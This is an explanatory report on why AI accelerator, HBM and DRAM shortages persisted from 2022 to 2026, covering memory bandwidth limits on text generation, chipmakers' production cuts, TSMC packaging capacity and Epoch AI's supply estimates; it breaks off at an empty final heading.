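# Why AI memory and accelerator shortages persist

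## AI accelerators, high-bandwidth memory and how memory chips are sold

Since 2023 the companies that build AI data centers have wanted more hardware than the chip industry could make. The shortage began with AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, and later spread to memory. Most of the scarce memory is DRAM, the fast working memory in phones, computers and servers, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Accelerators use an expensive form of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Three companies make nearly all HBM, in the same factories as ordinary DRAM, so a boom in AI data centers can raise laptop prices.

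DRAM makers took in nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research. Higher prices accounted for most of the rise, TechRadar reported in *Memory price skyrockets*. HBM revenue nearly doubled, but its share of the total fell because revenue from DDR, the ordinary memory in computers and servers, rose 500% from a year earlier, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

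Much of the money comes from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. The research firm TrendForce estimated in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that their investment would grow 98% in 2026. DRAM and flash memory, which keeps data without power, would take 47% of their investment that year and 68% in 2027.

### Inside an accelerator

An accelerator such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU is a package of many dies. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, the disc on which a factory makes chips. One or more processor dies in the middle do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit right beside them. A thin sheet of silicon under both, called the interposer, contains the wiring that connects the memory to the processor. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC joins the parts in a process called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.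 A shortage of this advanced packaging was the first thing to hold back accelerator output.

Memory makers build HBM by stacking DRAM dies much like those in a computer. They etch fine holes through each die and fill them with metal to make vertical electrical connections. Tiny solder bumps join each die to the one below, and a base die at the bottom passes signals between the stack and the processor. The first HBM, in 2013, had at most four layers of DRAM. HBM4, introduced in 2026, allows sixteen, and a single bad layer or joint can ruin the stack.

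HBM is designed for high bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second. A stack's bandwidth is the number of data pins multiplied by the speed of each pin. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares an HBM4 stack with a DDR5 module, the usual memory of a new server. The stack has 2,048 data pins, each carrying 6.4 gigabits a second, for a total of 1,638 gigabytes a second. The module's pins run at the same speed, but it has only 64 of them and delivers 51 gigabytes a second, so the stack's 32-fold advantage comes entirely from having more pins. An ordinary circuit board has no room for thousands of wires between each stack and the processor, but the interposer does, which is why HBM has been used with advanced packaging.

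The module does better in other respects. It holds 64 gigabytes and draws 12 watts, while the HBM stack holds 48 gigabytes and draws 40 watts. But the stack can transfer its entire contents in about 0.03 seconds, compared with 1.25 seconds for the module.

HBM stacks have become faster and taller over successive generations, and Nvidia has put more of them on each accelerator. The bandwidths below are the maximum for each generation, and products often run slower.

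| Generation | Introduced | Data pins per stack | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Most DRAM dies per stack | Nvidia accelerator and its number of stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 307 | 8 | V100: 4 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 461 | 12 | A100: 5 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 819 | 12 | H100: 5 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 1,254 | 16 | Blackwell B100: 8 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 16 | Rubin R100: 8 |

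Source: Ma and Patterson.

Taller stacks are harder to make, which raises the price of HBM. A gigabyte of HBM cost 35% more in 2025 than in 2023, while a gigabyte of DDR4, an older type of ordinary DRAM, cost 46% less in 2025 than in 2022. Prices of every kind of memory surged in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect the two trends to keep diverging in the long run. HBM also takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as DDR5, according to *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* (2026), so a factory that switches wafers from DDR5 to HBM loses about three bits of DDR5 for each bit of HBM it gains.

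Memory makers can no longer count on denser chips to make up the shortfall quickly. They used to quadruple the capacity of a DRAM die every three to six years, but quadrupling it from the 8 gigabits of 2014 will take more than ten years. Producing more memory therefore increasingly requires more wafers, which need more factory space.

### Why memory limits text generation

A large language model consists mainly of billions of numbers, called weights, which the accelerator multiplies by other numbers that represent the text. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. The model answers a request in two phases, which strain the hardware in different ways.

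In the first phase, called prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt at once, so it can read each weight from memory a single time and use it for every token in the prompt. The arithmetic takes longer than the reading, so a faster processor helps. Training works in much the same way. In the second phase, called decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. For every token, the accelerator reads all the weights again and uses each one once. It also reads the stored context, or key-value cache, which holds numbers the model computed for every earlier token and would otherwise have to recompute.

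Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes (Patel and Singh, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026). An accelerator with eight HBM4 stacks, as many as Nvidia's Rubin has, can read about 13,100 gigabytes a second if each stack delivers 1,638. At that rate, reading all the weights once for each token takes 10.7 milliseconds, so a single user cannot get more than 94 tokens a second, or about 70 words. A faster processor would not raise that limit. With eight DDR5 modules instead of the HBM, the limit would be about three tokens a second.

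The arithmetic for each token is small by comparison. It takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, 140 billion operations in all. A processor that performs a thousand trillion operations a second finishes them in 0.14 milliseconds and sits idle almost 99% of the time.

The roofline model, a standard formula in computer engineering, makes the same point in general terms:

usable speed = the smaller of P and B × I

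Here P is the processor's peak speed, B is the memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations the processor performs for each byte it reads. In the example, I is 1 because each two-byte weight takes part in two operations. B × I is therefore 13.1 trillion operations a second, far below the P of 1,000 trillion. During prefill with a thousand-token prompt, the accelerator uses each weight a thousand times, so I rises to about 1,000 and the processor becomes the limit instead of memory.

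The stored context adds to the data that must be read for each new token. For a model of this kind, it takes up 2 × L × h × d × n × 2 bytes, where L is the number of layers, h the number of parallel sets of keys and values in each layer, d the length of each key or value, and n the number of tokens in the context. The first 2 accounts for storing both a key and a value, and the last for the two bytes each number occupies. For Llama 3 70B, this comes to about a third of a megabyte per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for a context of 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes for one of 128,000, the length of a long book. With the long context, the maximum speed falls from 94 tokens a second to 72.

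Companies that run models recover much of the wasted capacity by serving many users at once, because one pass over the weights then yields a token for every user. Serving 32 users with contexts of 4,000 tokens requires the same reading per step as serving one user with 128,000, but produces up to 2,300 tokens a second in total instead of 72. The saving applies only to the weights, because every user has a separate context. Patel and Singh conclude that bandwidth still limits the part of the model that reads the stored context, however many users share the machine. Memory capacity also limits sharing. Eight stacks of 48 gigabytes hold 384 gigabytes, and the weights take up 140 of that, which leaves room for only five contexts of 128,000 tokens.

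Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for any one token. Mixtral 8×7B, for instance, has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion at a time. This reduces the data read from memory for each token, but all the weights still have to be stored there. Other changes in AI have increased the demand on memory. Reasoning models write long intermediate text before they answer, which means more tokens per question and a longer stored context. According to Ma and Patterson, the speed of Nvidia's GPUs at 64-bit arithmetic also grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold. A chip designer who wants an accelerator to generate text faster has to buy more or better HBM.

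### The firms in the chain

Three companies dominate DRAM. In the third quarter of 2026, the South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix had 37.8% and 28.7% of the world's DRAM revenue, and the American company Micron had 20.6%, according to TrendForce figures that Evertiq published in *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The same three make the HBM for the leading accelerators. The largest of the others is CXMT of China, with 9% by Counterpoint's count, as 凤凰网 reported. The Taiwanese companies Nanya, Winbond and PSMC sell mainly older types of DRAM. Their sales have grown quickly because the big three have moved to newer production processes and left gaps in the supply of older types.

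TSMC has an even stronger position in its part of the chain. It has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the most advanced processor dies and controls essentially all CoWoS packaging, according to *AI Chip Components*, a set of estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI regards processor wafers, CoWoS and HBM as the three main limits on accelerator production. An accelerator needs all three, so a shortage of one limits production even if the other two are plentiful.

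Chip designers place the orders, and Nvidia is by far the largest. Patel and Singh cite a projection that it will keep 70–75% of the accelerator market through the decade. AMD also sells GPUs, Google designs TPUs, and Amazon designs a chip called Trainium. These four companies took the large majority of the world's HBM and CoWoS in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the parts for their accelerators cost about $53 billion in 2025. That excludes everything around the accelerator, such as ordinary processors, networking, cooling and the building. Epoch AI's estimates assume that manufacturers use processor wafers 12 weeks before the finished chip is sold, and packaging and HBM 8 weeks before.

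Cloud companies, at the end of the chain, buy accelerators from Nvidia and AMD. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, and compete with Nvidia for the same HBM and packaging. All cloud companies need ordinary DRAM too, because accelerators work alongside conventional processors that have their own memory. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, each of those processors comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation, according to Counterpoint's figures in 凤凰网. When a cloud company orders more AI servers, it therefore increases demand for both HBM and ordinary DRAM, which come from the same factories.

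### Contract and spot prices

DRAM is close to a commodity. In *Measurement of DRAM Prices* (1993), the economist Kenneth Flamm described chips from different makers as near-perfect substitutes because they came in the same packages, met the same basic specifications and could replace one another in a given machine. Large buyers still tested each maker's chips at length before using them. One industry source told Flamm that approving a second supplier for a part already in use cost $120,000, which gave buyers a reason to use few suppliers.

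Flamm found that memory chips reached users in three ways. Large equipment manufacturers negotiated a contract price directly with the chipmakers. Smaller customers bought from authorized distributors. Everyone else used the spot market, where brokers, independent dealers and speculators traded batches of chips for immediate delivery, without the maker's warranty. An industry estimate from early 1989 put contracts at 70% of sales and the other two channels at 15% each. The contract share has since risen to over 90% of the DRAM market, according to TrendForce's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019).

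For a long time, memory contracts were fairly short and simple. Computer makers and their suppliers settled most PC memory prices quarterly, as TrendForce noted in *DRAM Contract Price Oct. 2020* (2020). During the present shortage, Samsung and SK hynix began replacing fixed prices with terms that let them adjust the price after delivery, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK hynix shorten memory contracts*. By late 2026, multi-year agreements with price ceilings covered nearly half of purchases by volume.

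Spot prices can mislead traders, who often treat them as an early sign of where contract prices will go. In July 2019 spot prices jumped by 24% after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea, but the contract price of the standard 8-gigabyte module fell 10.5% that month, from $28.50 to $25.50. Memory makers held three to five months of unsold stock, and the spot market was too small to absorb it.

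Spot and contract prices have diverged in both directions during 2026. In March, spot prices fell because consumers were buying less at the new retail prices, while contract prices soared (TrendForce, *DRAM Contract Price Mar. 2026*, 2026). By July, contract increases had slowed, but DDR5 spot prices were still climbing, which Han (2026) attributed in *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs* to AI and server demand using up the available supply. Part of the explanation is probably a cut in supply to module makers, which buy loose DRAM chips and mount them on the circuit boards that go into computers. Module makers supply much of the retail trade, and *DRAM Contract Price Jul. 2026* (TrendForce, 2026) reported that chipmakers were giving priority to cloud servers and had drastically cut the number of chips they allotted to module makers.

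Big buyers can end up in the smaller market too. PC brands that could not get enough memory under contract in March bought expensive stock from module makers. A company without a contract, or with one that doesn't cover its needs, pays whatever the remaining sellers ask, so the same chip can cost two buyers very different amounts on the same day.

How far prices rise in a shortage depends on how readily buyers cut back. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 10% price rise cuts purchases by about 5%.

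When the elasticity of demand is low, a small shortage causes a large price increase. Suppose supply falls 10% short of what buyers want at the old price, and elasticity is constant. For buyers to give up that 10%, the price has to rise by a factor of 0.9^(−1/e), where e is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, the price rises 11%. At 0.2 it rises 69%, and at 0.1 it nearly triples.

Memory buyers differ a good deal in how they respond to higher prices. TrendForce judged that PC and phone makers, which have to pass the cost on to consumers, were approaching the limit of what they could absorb by the end of 2026. The North American cloud companies signed multi-year agreements and then ordered even more server memory, and Evertiq reported that these extra orders were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter. Their buying is consistent with low price elasticity but doesn't measure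 it, because their need for servers was growing while prices rose, and they might have bought even more if memory had stayed cheap.

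## Memory makers cut back and accelerator packaging runs short, 2022 to early 2025

Memory buyers respond weakly to price, which deepens gluts as well as shortages. If the elasticity of demand is 0.2, buyers absorb a 10% surplus only after the price falls 38%, to 1.1^(−1/0.2) = 0.62 of its earlier level.

Memory makers went through a glut in 2022 and 2023. Pandemic lockdowns had brought them almost unprecedented demand, DW reported, but households then bought fewer phones and computers. The price of SK hynix's DRAM fell about 20% between the second and third quarters of 2022, according to Al Jazeera's *SK Hynix says industry woes ‘unprecedented’, to cut investment* (2022). Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, called the glut the worst imbalance between supply and demand in 13 years, Fortune (2022) reported. The large cloud companies, whose orders would push up server memory prices in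 2026, were also cutting back. In early 2023 they were using up memory they had already bought, and Samsung (2023) expected them to stay cautious about spending on servers.

### Losses and cuts

SK hynix made an operating loss in the last quarter of 2022, its first in ten years (Park, 2023, *Chipmaker suffers quarterly loss for first time in 10 years*). It reported a larger loss the next quarter, 3.4 trillion won on revenue of 5.1 trillion, so it spent about 1.67 won for every won of sales. Samsung's chip division lost 4.58 trillion won in the same quarter.

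In October 2022, SK hynix announced that it would more than halve its investment in 2023 and make fewer of its less profitable products (SK hynix, 2022). Daum's *SK hynix to halve capex ‘23 with Q3 income off over 60%* reported that an executive compared the cut to the company's cut during the 2008–2009 financial crisis. Micron first cut wafer starts by about 20%, according to Semiconductor Digest. By June 2023 the reduction was close to 30%, according to Micron's *Further reducing wafer starts to approach 30% in both DRAM and NAND* (2023).

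Samsung had insisted that it would not cut output artificially. But on April 7, 2023, it told regulators that it was lowering memory production to a "meaningful level", Kim and Hwang (2023) reported in *Samsung’s chip output cut*. The company had not publicized a production cut since 1998, according to Asia News Network's *Samsung posts worst quarterly earnings in 14 years*. Later that month SK hynix told analysts that every supplier was now cutting, The Asia Business Daily reported.

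| Company | Loss | Output | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 7.73 trillion won (operating, 2023) | Fewer low-profit products from late 2022 | Planned to spend less than half of 2022's 19 trillion won in 2023 |
| Micron | $5.83 billion (net, year to August 2023) | Wafer starts down about 20%, then nearly 30% | $7.0 billion, down from $12.0 billion |
| Samsung's chip division | 14.88 trillion won (operating, 2023) | Cut from April 2023, size undisclosed | 48.4 trillion won in 2023 |

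The figure for SK hynix's full-year loss comes from SK hynix (2024), and the figure for Samsung's full-year investment comes from Samsung (2024). Samsung's loss is from NECN, and Micron's figures are from its *Increasing demand and disciplined supply improving industry outlook* (2023).

Samsung's numbers include its processor business, so they aren't directly comparable with the others, but they do show that the largest memory maker kept building through the slump. In early 2023, at its Pyeongtaek site, it was finishing the infrastructure of the P3 factory building and putting up the frame of the next one, P4. Later that year it added capacity for HBM and DDR5. SK hynix and Micron came much closer to stopping investment in 2023 than Samsung did.

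### The DRAM cycle

Analysts still call memory "a very cyclical industry", as one did in Morningstar's *Forget SpaceX—SK Hynix’s Record US IPO Tests the AI Trade’s Hottest Corner*. High prices make a new factory look profitable, and every maker sees the same prices, so they tend to order factories at around the same time. The factories take years to build, and prices stay high in the meantime, which encourages more orders. The factories then start producing close together, supply overshoots demand and prices collapse.

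Micron's accounts for the year to August 2023 help explain why memory gluts last so long. Its revenue halved, from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion, but the cost of the goods it sold stayed at about $17 billion, because most of a memory maker's costs don't fall when its prices do. Micron's largest cost was $7.8 billion of depreciation, an accounting charge for factories and machines it had already paid for. Because that charge uses no cash, the company's operations brought in $1.6 billion even as it reported a $5.8 billion loss.

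A maker in this position earns more by running a factory than by idling it, as long as each chip sells for more than the materials, labor and electricity that go into it. If every maker does this, they keep adding to the glut. Micron's unsold stock grew from $6.7 billion to $8.4 billion over the year, even after the company wrote down part of the stock's value. Makers usually cut production only once stock has piled up, and by then they are also short of money for new factories.

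Production cuts are much easier to reverse than investment cuts. A company can restart idle machines when prices recover, but if it didn't order a factory, it still has to order and build it.

### What 2026 lost in 2023

KitGuru's *SK Group chairman claims ongoing memory shortage* reports that Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK hynix's parent company, said in 2026 that it takes four to five years to secure more wafers and build more clean rooms, the dust-free halls that hold chipmaking machines. At that speed, a factory begun in 2023 would produce its first chips in 2027 or 2028. It could have helped in 2026 only if the company had built it in three years or started from an unfinished building.

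The cuts affected 2026 more directly by reducing spending on equipment. Micron planned to cut its spending on chipmaking equipment by more than half in the year to August 2023, and to cut it again the following year, according to DIGITIMES. SK hynix kept spending on new wafer capacity to a minimum. Even in January 2024, after its first profitable quarter in a year, it planned to raise investment as little as possible. So the pause lasted about two years, and memory prices were already recovering for much of the second year.

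Micron also lost capacity that it could not quickly restore. Newer DRAM processes put more bits on each wafer but need more manufacturing steps. In earlier downturns, Micron would have bought extra machines for those steps, but this time it moved idle machines from its older production lines, as an executive explained in Insider Monkey's *Micron Technology, Inc. (NASDAQ:MU) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. If a new process needs 25% more steps, for example, the same machines can process only 80% as many wafers. In its *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (September 2023), Micron said that its wafer starts would stay well below 2022 levels "for the foreseeable future" and that adding capacity back would take a long time. It assumed that its competitors had lost capacity in the same way.

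Micron put much of its reduced spending into HBM. The company expected to double its spending on assembly and testing in the year to August 2024, mainly to produce HBM3E. It also warned that HBM3E, whose dies are about twice the size of equivalent DDR5 dies, would take wafers away from other memory.

None of this caused a shortage at the time. Micron expected global DRAM demand, measured in bits, to grow by only a mid-single-digit percentage in 2023, compared with a long-term rate in the mid-teens. But slow supply growth can cause a shortage once demand returns to its usual path. SK hynix's output grew by about 11% a year from 2020 through the downturn and into the AI boom, according to Culpium's *What SK Hynix's IPO Prospectus Doesn't Tell You*. If supply and demand start out equal, and demand grows 15% a year while supply grows 11%, supply is 16% short after five years, even without a surge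 from AI. This is a rough example, but at an elasticity of 0.2, a 16% gap would more than double prices.

### The rush for Nvidia's H100

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, soon after Nvidia started shipping the H100, its new accelerator for data centers. AI and cloud companies then tried to buy far more H100s than Nvidia could deliver. At first this did little to increase demand for ordinary memory, so memory makers were still losing money. Data center operators moved money from traditional servers to AI servers, and Micron expected total server sales in 2023 to fall for the first time since 2016.

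Analysts at the bank UBS estimated in February 2024 that the wait for an H100 had dropped to three or four months, from eight to eleven months before. There is little public evidence on which customers Nvidia supplied first, because the company doesn't publish the order in which it fills requests. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that same month that Nvidia tried to allocate accelerators fairly and avoided sending them to customers whose data centers weren't ready. That policy would favor buyers that already had buildings and power, as the large cloud companies did.

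Factors other than size also mattered. Nvidia announced in June 2023 that CoreWeave, then a small cloud company, was running a cluster of 3,584 H100s. Nvidia had invested in CoreWeave that April. The investment may not have gotten CoreWeave priority, since the company specialized in Nvidia hardware and had ordered a lot of it. But Nvidia had an interest in helping new cloud companies grow, because the largest cloud companies were designing their own accelerators.

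### Why packaging was the limit

In September 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that the company was short of CoWoS packaging rather than AI chips, and could meet about 80% of its customers' needs. Nvidia therefore couldn't shorten the queue for its accelerators just by ordering more processor dies.

Accelerator designers could get more processor dies by outbidding other customers for factory capacity. The factories that make these dies also supply phones, PCs and networking equipment, and Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about 7% of the world's most advanced processor wafers in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Designers could not take much packaging capacity from other products, because they already bought nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. Conventional packaging was no substitute because HBM needs an interposer, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components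 Explorer* (2026) explains. Until TSMC installed more machines, more packaging for one designer meant less for another.

Packaging was also a small part of the cost of an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $22.0 billion on accelerator parts in 2024, including $4.0 billion, or 18%, on CoWoS packaging. They would presumably have paid much more to get more CoWoS capacity, but higher prices couldn't immediately add packaging lines.

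The number of wafers that TSMC has to package follows from a short formula:

packaging wafers = accelerators ÷ (packages per wafer × share of packages that work)

An H100 package holds a processor die of 814 square millimeters and six positions for HBM stacks, five of them in use. Each position takes up 121 square millimeters, so the package needs at least 1,540 square millimeters of interposer. A standard wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, enough for 45 packages in theory. The realistic number is about 30, because rectangles fit badly on a round wafer and need gaps between them. If 97% of the packages work, a million H100s require about 34,000 wafers, which was more than two months of TSMC's CoWoS output at the end of 2023.

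A failed package is expensive because TSMC usually has to throw away the processor and the memory attached to it. Epoch AI estimates that 95–99% of packages work with the established version of the process, which TSMC used for the H100. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, needed a newer version called CoWoS-L, which had more failures until a change to the design masks fixed most of the problem in late 2024.

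### TSMC expands

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry analysts' estimates for the end of each year. The analysts put it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. By these estimates, capacity more than doubled in 2024 and nearly doubled again in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that it grew in a straight line between those dates.

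The queue did not shrink as fast as capacity grew, partly because the packages got bigger. A Blackwell package has two large processor dies and eight HBM stacks and needs about 2,600 square millimeters of interposer, nearly 70% more than an H100. By the same rough arithmetic, a million Blackwells take 57,000 wafers, compared with 34,000 for a million H100s. Each Blackwell does far more computing than an H100, so buyers got more computing per wafer, but TSMC's added capacity produced fewer additional accelerators than it would have if packages had stayed the same size.

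Packaging was tightest in the winter of 2024–2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of TSMC's capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Some of that capacity went into accelerators that Nvidia then couldn't sell. In April 2025 the US government restricted exports of the H20, a model Nvidia had made for China, which left the company with 600,000 to 700,000 of them. TSMC had packaged most of these between December and February. At 30 packages per wafer, the unsold H20s used about 22,000 wafers, or roughly a sixth of a quarter's capacity at the time.

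The share dropped to 83% in the second quarter of 2025 and stayed between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. Epoch AI's figures imply that the four designers increased their use from about 130,000 wafers in the first quarter to 160,000 in the last, but TSMC's capacity grew faster.

The announcement of Epoch AI's data tool says the four designers still take roughly 80–85% of packaging, while a separate Epoch AI analysis gives more than 90% for 2025. The lower figure describes the months after the squeeze had eased, and including the tight first quarter raises the calendar-year average to about 87%. The higher figure covers a period that starts about eight weeks before the calendar year, to match when TSMC packaged the chips sold in 2025. TSMC had less capacity in late 2024 than in late 2025, so its capacity over the earlier period was only 580,000 to 625,000 wafers, compared with about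 644,000 in the calendar year. The calendar-year estimate has the four designers using about 560,000 wafers, which would be about 93% of the smaller total. The difference in period is therefore enough to explain the gap, although the two analyses also treat half-finished accelerators differently.

In both figures, the remainder includes unused capacity, but also packaging for designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, such as Microsoft and Meta, and errors in the estimates. Spare capacity could also be of the wrong kind. In mid-2025, stocks were building up in the older version of CoWoS while the version that Blackwell needed remained in short supply.

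According to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, TrendForce still saw a shortfall of about 20% in early 2026 and expected it to narrow to about 10% by the end of the year. By then TSMC was heading for 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month, about ten times its capacity at the end of 2023. Accelerators remained scarce because, from 2025, designers had more trouble getting HBM than getting it packaged.

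## High-bandwidth memory becomes the limit and a few buyers take nearly all of it, 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025. They used a similar share of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor wafers. Apple alone probably takes more of TSMC's newest wafers than all four combined. HBM had few other buyers to outbid, so each of the four could get more only from a rival's share or from new production.

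The supply of HBM tightened as packaging constraints eased. According to Epoch AI, the four designers used 64% to 68% of the HBM supply throughout 2024, and their share rose to about 85% in the first quarter of 2025, 92% in the third and 97% in the fourth. By then, SK hynix and Micron had sold all the HBM they could make in 2025.

### How Epoch AI estimated the shares

Memory makers don't consistently publish their HBM revenue, and chip designers don't publish how many accelerators of each type they make. Epoch AI therefore estimates the number of accelerators from sales. For Nvidia and AMD, it splits reported revenue among products and divides by an average selling price. For Google's TPUs, it relies mainly on the earnings of Broadcom, which helps Google produce them.

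Because TSMC attaches the memory about eight weeks before the sale, Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of an accelerator's HBM to the previous quarter and one-third to the quarter of the sale. It then adds accelerators that the designers made but had not sold, including those that export rules had stranded. The amount of HBM follows from a formula:

HBM used, in dollars = accelerators × gigabytes per accelerator × price per gigabyte ÷ share of packages that work

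The last term covers the HBM stacks that TSMC throws away with failed packages. For example, 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 accelerators, with 288 gigabytes each, contain 28.8 million gigabytes of HBM. If 95% of packages work, making them uses 30.3 million gigabytes.

Epoch AI also measures supply in dollars. Micron put the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. To split those totals into quarters, Epoch AI divides one memory maker's HBM revenue by its estimated market share. For example, if a maker has $4 billion of HBM revenue and half the market, the total is $8 billion.

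Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each one a range and runs the calculation 10,000 times, drawing a new value from every range each time. It reports the middle result and the interval that contains 90% of the results.

The estimated share depends heavily on the assumed price of HBM. Epoch AI estimates supply from what memory makers earned from HBM, and use by multiplying gigabytes by a price taken from press reports and analysts. If that price is 5% too high, a true share of 86% comes out as 90%. In about 5% of the simulations for 2025, the four designers' use was greater than total supply. Their share by value may also exceed their share by gigabytes, because they probably buy newer and more expensive HBM than other customers do.

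TrendForce's estimate for 2025 is slightly higher than Epoch AI's. It gives Nvidia 68% of HBM by value, AMD 10%, Google 9% and Amazon 8%, for a total of 95%. In Epoch AI's full dataset, their shares are 69%, 7%, 8% and 6%, for a total of 90%. The dataset also puts the designers' share of advanced processor wafers at 10%, rather than the 12% in Epoch AI's headline estimate. These differences are too small to change the conclusion that the four companies take nearly all HBM but only a small share of advanced processor wafers.

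Quarterly figures are less reliable than annual ones, and the 97% for the end of 2025 is especially uncertain because it includes HBM that Nvidia had bought but not yet used. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in late January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of Nvidia's inventory to GPUs and assumes that HBM makes up about half of the raw materials for them, or roughly $1.4 billion. It assigns 70% of that HBM to the last quarter of 2025, about 9% of the quarter's world supply, though some of it may have arrived in January.

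### More memory on each accelerator

The four designers spent $12.1 billion on HBM in 2024 and $31.5 billion in 2025. That increase accounts for nearly two-thirds of the growth in their spending on accelerator parts.

| Part | 2024 (billion dollars) | 2025 (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 12.1 | 31.5 |
| CoWoS packaging | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| Processor dies | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| Other parts, such as circuit boards and power delivery | 2.8 | 5.3 |
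| Total | 22.0 | 52.1 |

Source: Epoch AI.

Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of component cost in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. If only the cost of HBM is uncertain, the ranges are 48–56% and 60–67%, which don't overlap. The ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73%, and overlap, if HBM is at one extreme of its cost range and every other part is at the opposite extreme. That combination is unlikely, so the share probably did rise, though the size of the increase is less certain.

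Higher prices explain only part of the increase in spending. Even if the whole 35% rise in the price per gigabyte since 2023 had happened in 2025, the designers would still have bought about 1.9 times as many gigabytes as the year before.

Much of the extra HBM went into giving each accelerator more memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, the H200 has 141, the B200 has 192 and the B300 has 288. The weights of Llama 3 70B occupy 140 gigabytes, so they don't fit on one H100. They fit on an H200 with one gigabyte to spare, too little for even a single context of 4,000 tokens. A B300 has 148 gigabytes left over, enough for more than a hundred such contexts, so one accelerator can serve many users at once.

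The change from the B200 to the B300 also helps explain why HBM replaced packaging as the limit. Both have eight HBM stacks, but the B300's are taller and hold 36 gigabytes each instead of 24, so the B300 needs 50% more HBM and about the same amount of packaging. As TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, Nvidia was moving customers to the B300, which made up 63% of its unit sales by the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI noted that Google's TPU v7 also carries more memory than its predecessors.

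Designers were making more accelerators too. Amazon's output of Trainium2 chips rose from about 210,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to 335,000 in the last. Nvidia's spending on HBM grew 2.9-fold over the year, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion. Replacing every H200 with a B300 would alone have doubled its HBM use. That leaves a factor of roughly 1.4 for extra accelerators and higher prices, although Nvidia's actual product mix was more complicated in both years. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM rose from 46% to 69%.

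The total HBM bandwidth in shipped accelerators has been growing even faster, 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI.

### The loss of Chinese buyers

Chinese companies were large buyers of HBM in 2024, and they stockpiled it before US restrictions on its export to China took effect at the end of December. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped them about seven million stacks that month. Epoch AI assumes that most were 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM2E, an older generation. At that size and $12–15 a gigabyte, the seven million stacks would have cost $1.3–1.7 billion.

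That rush shows up in Epoch AI's estimates as HBM that none of the four American designers used. This remainder reached 36% of world supply ($2.65 billion) in the last quarter of 2024 and fell to 15% ($940 million) in the next quarter. The fall fits the timing of the controls well, but the remainder, like the one for packaging, also includes HBM used by untracked designers and errors in the estimates.

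Epoch AI argues that the controls redirected a meaningful part of the supply to American designers. The effect looks smaller in the annual totals than in the quarterly swing. Everyone outside the four designers bought about $5.9 billion of HBM in 2024 and $3.5 billion in 2025, a drop of $2.4 billion. The four designers' purchases rose by $19.4 billion, so about seven-eighths of the increase came from growth in the market. If the other buyers had kept spending $5.9 billion, the four would still have had 83% of the HBM in 2025, up from about 67% in 2024.

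This calculation probably understates the effect of the controls, because Chinese companies would have wanted to buy more in 2025, as everyone else did. But Nvidia needed newer memory than the stacks they lost. Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator uses four stacks of HBM2E, while Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use HBM3E. Samsung could not ship its unsold HBM2E to Nvidia for the B300 and first had to move the production capacity to a newer stack and get Nvidia's approval for it.

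Some HBM still reached China inside finished accelerators. Nvidia sold about 350,000 H20s in the first quarter of 2025, before the US restricted those as well. Export policy also tied up HBM in the US supply chain. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia probably meant to sell them to Chinese customers once Washington approved the exports. Those accelerators contained about 99 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for 340,000 B300s.

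### Why HBM goes to so few firms

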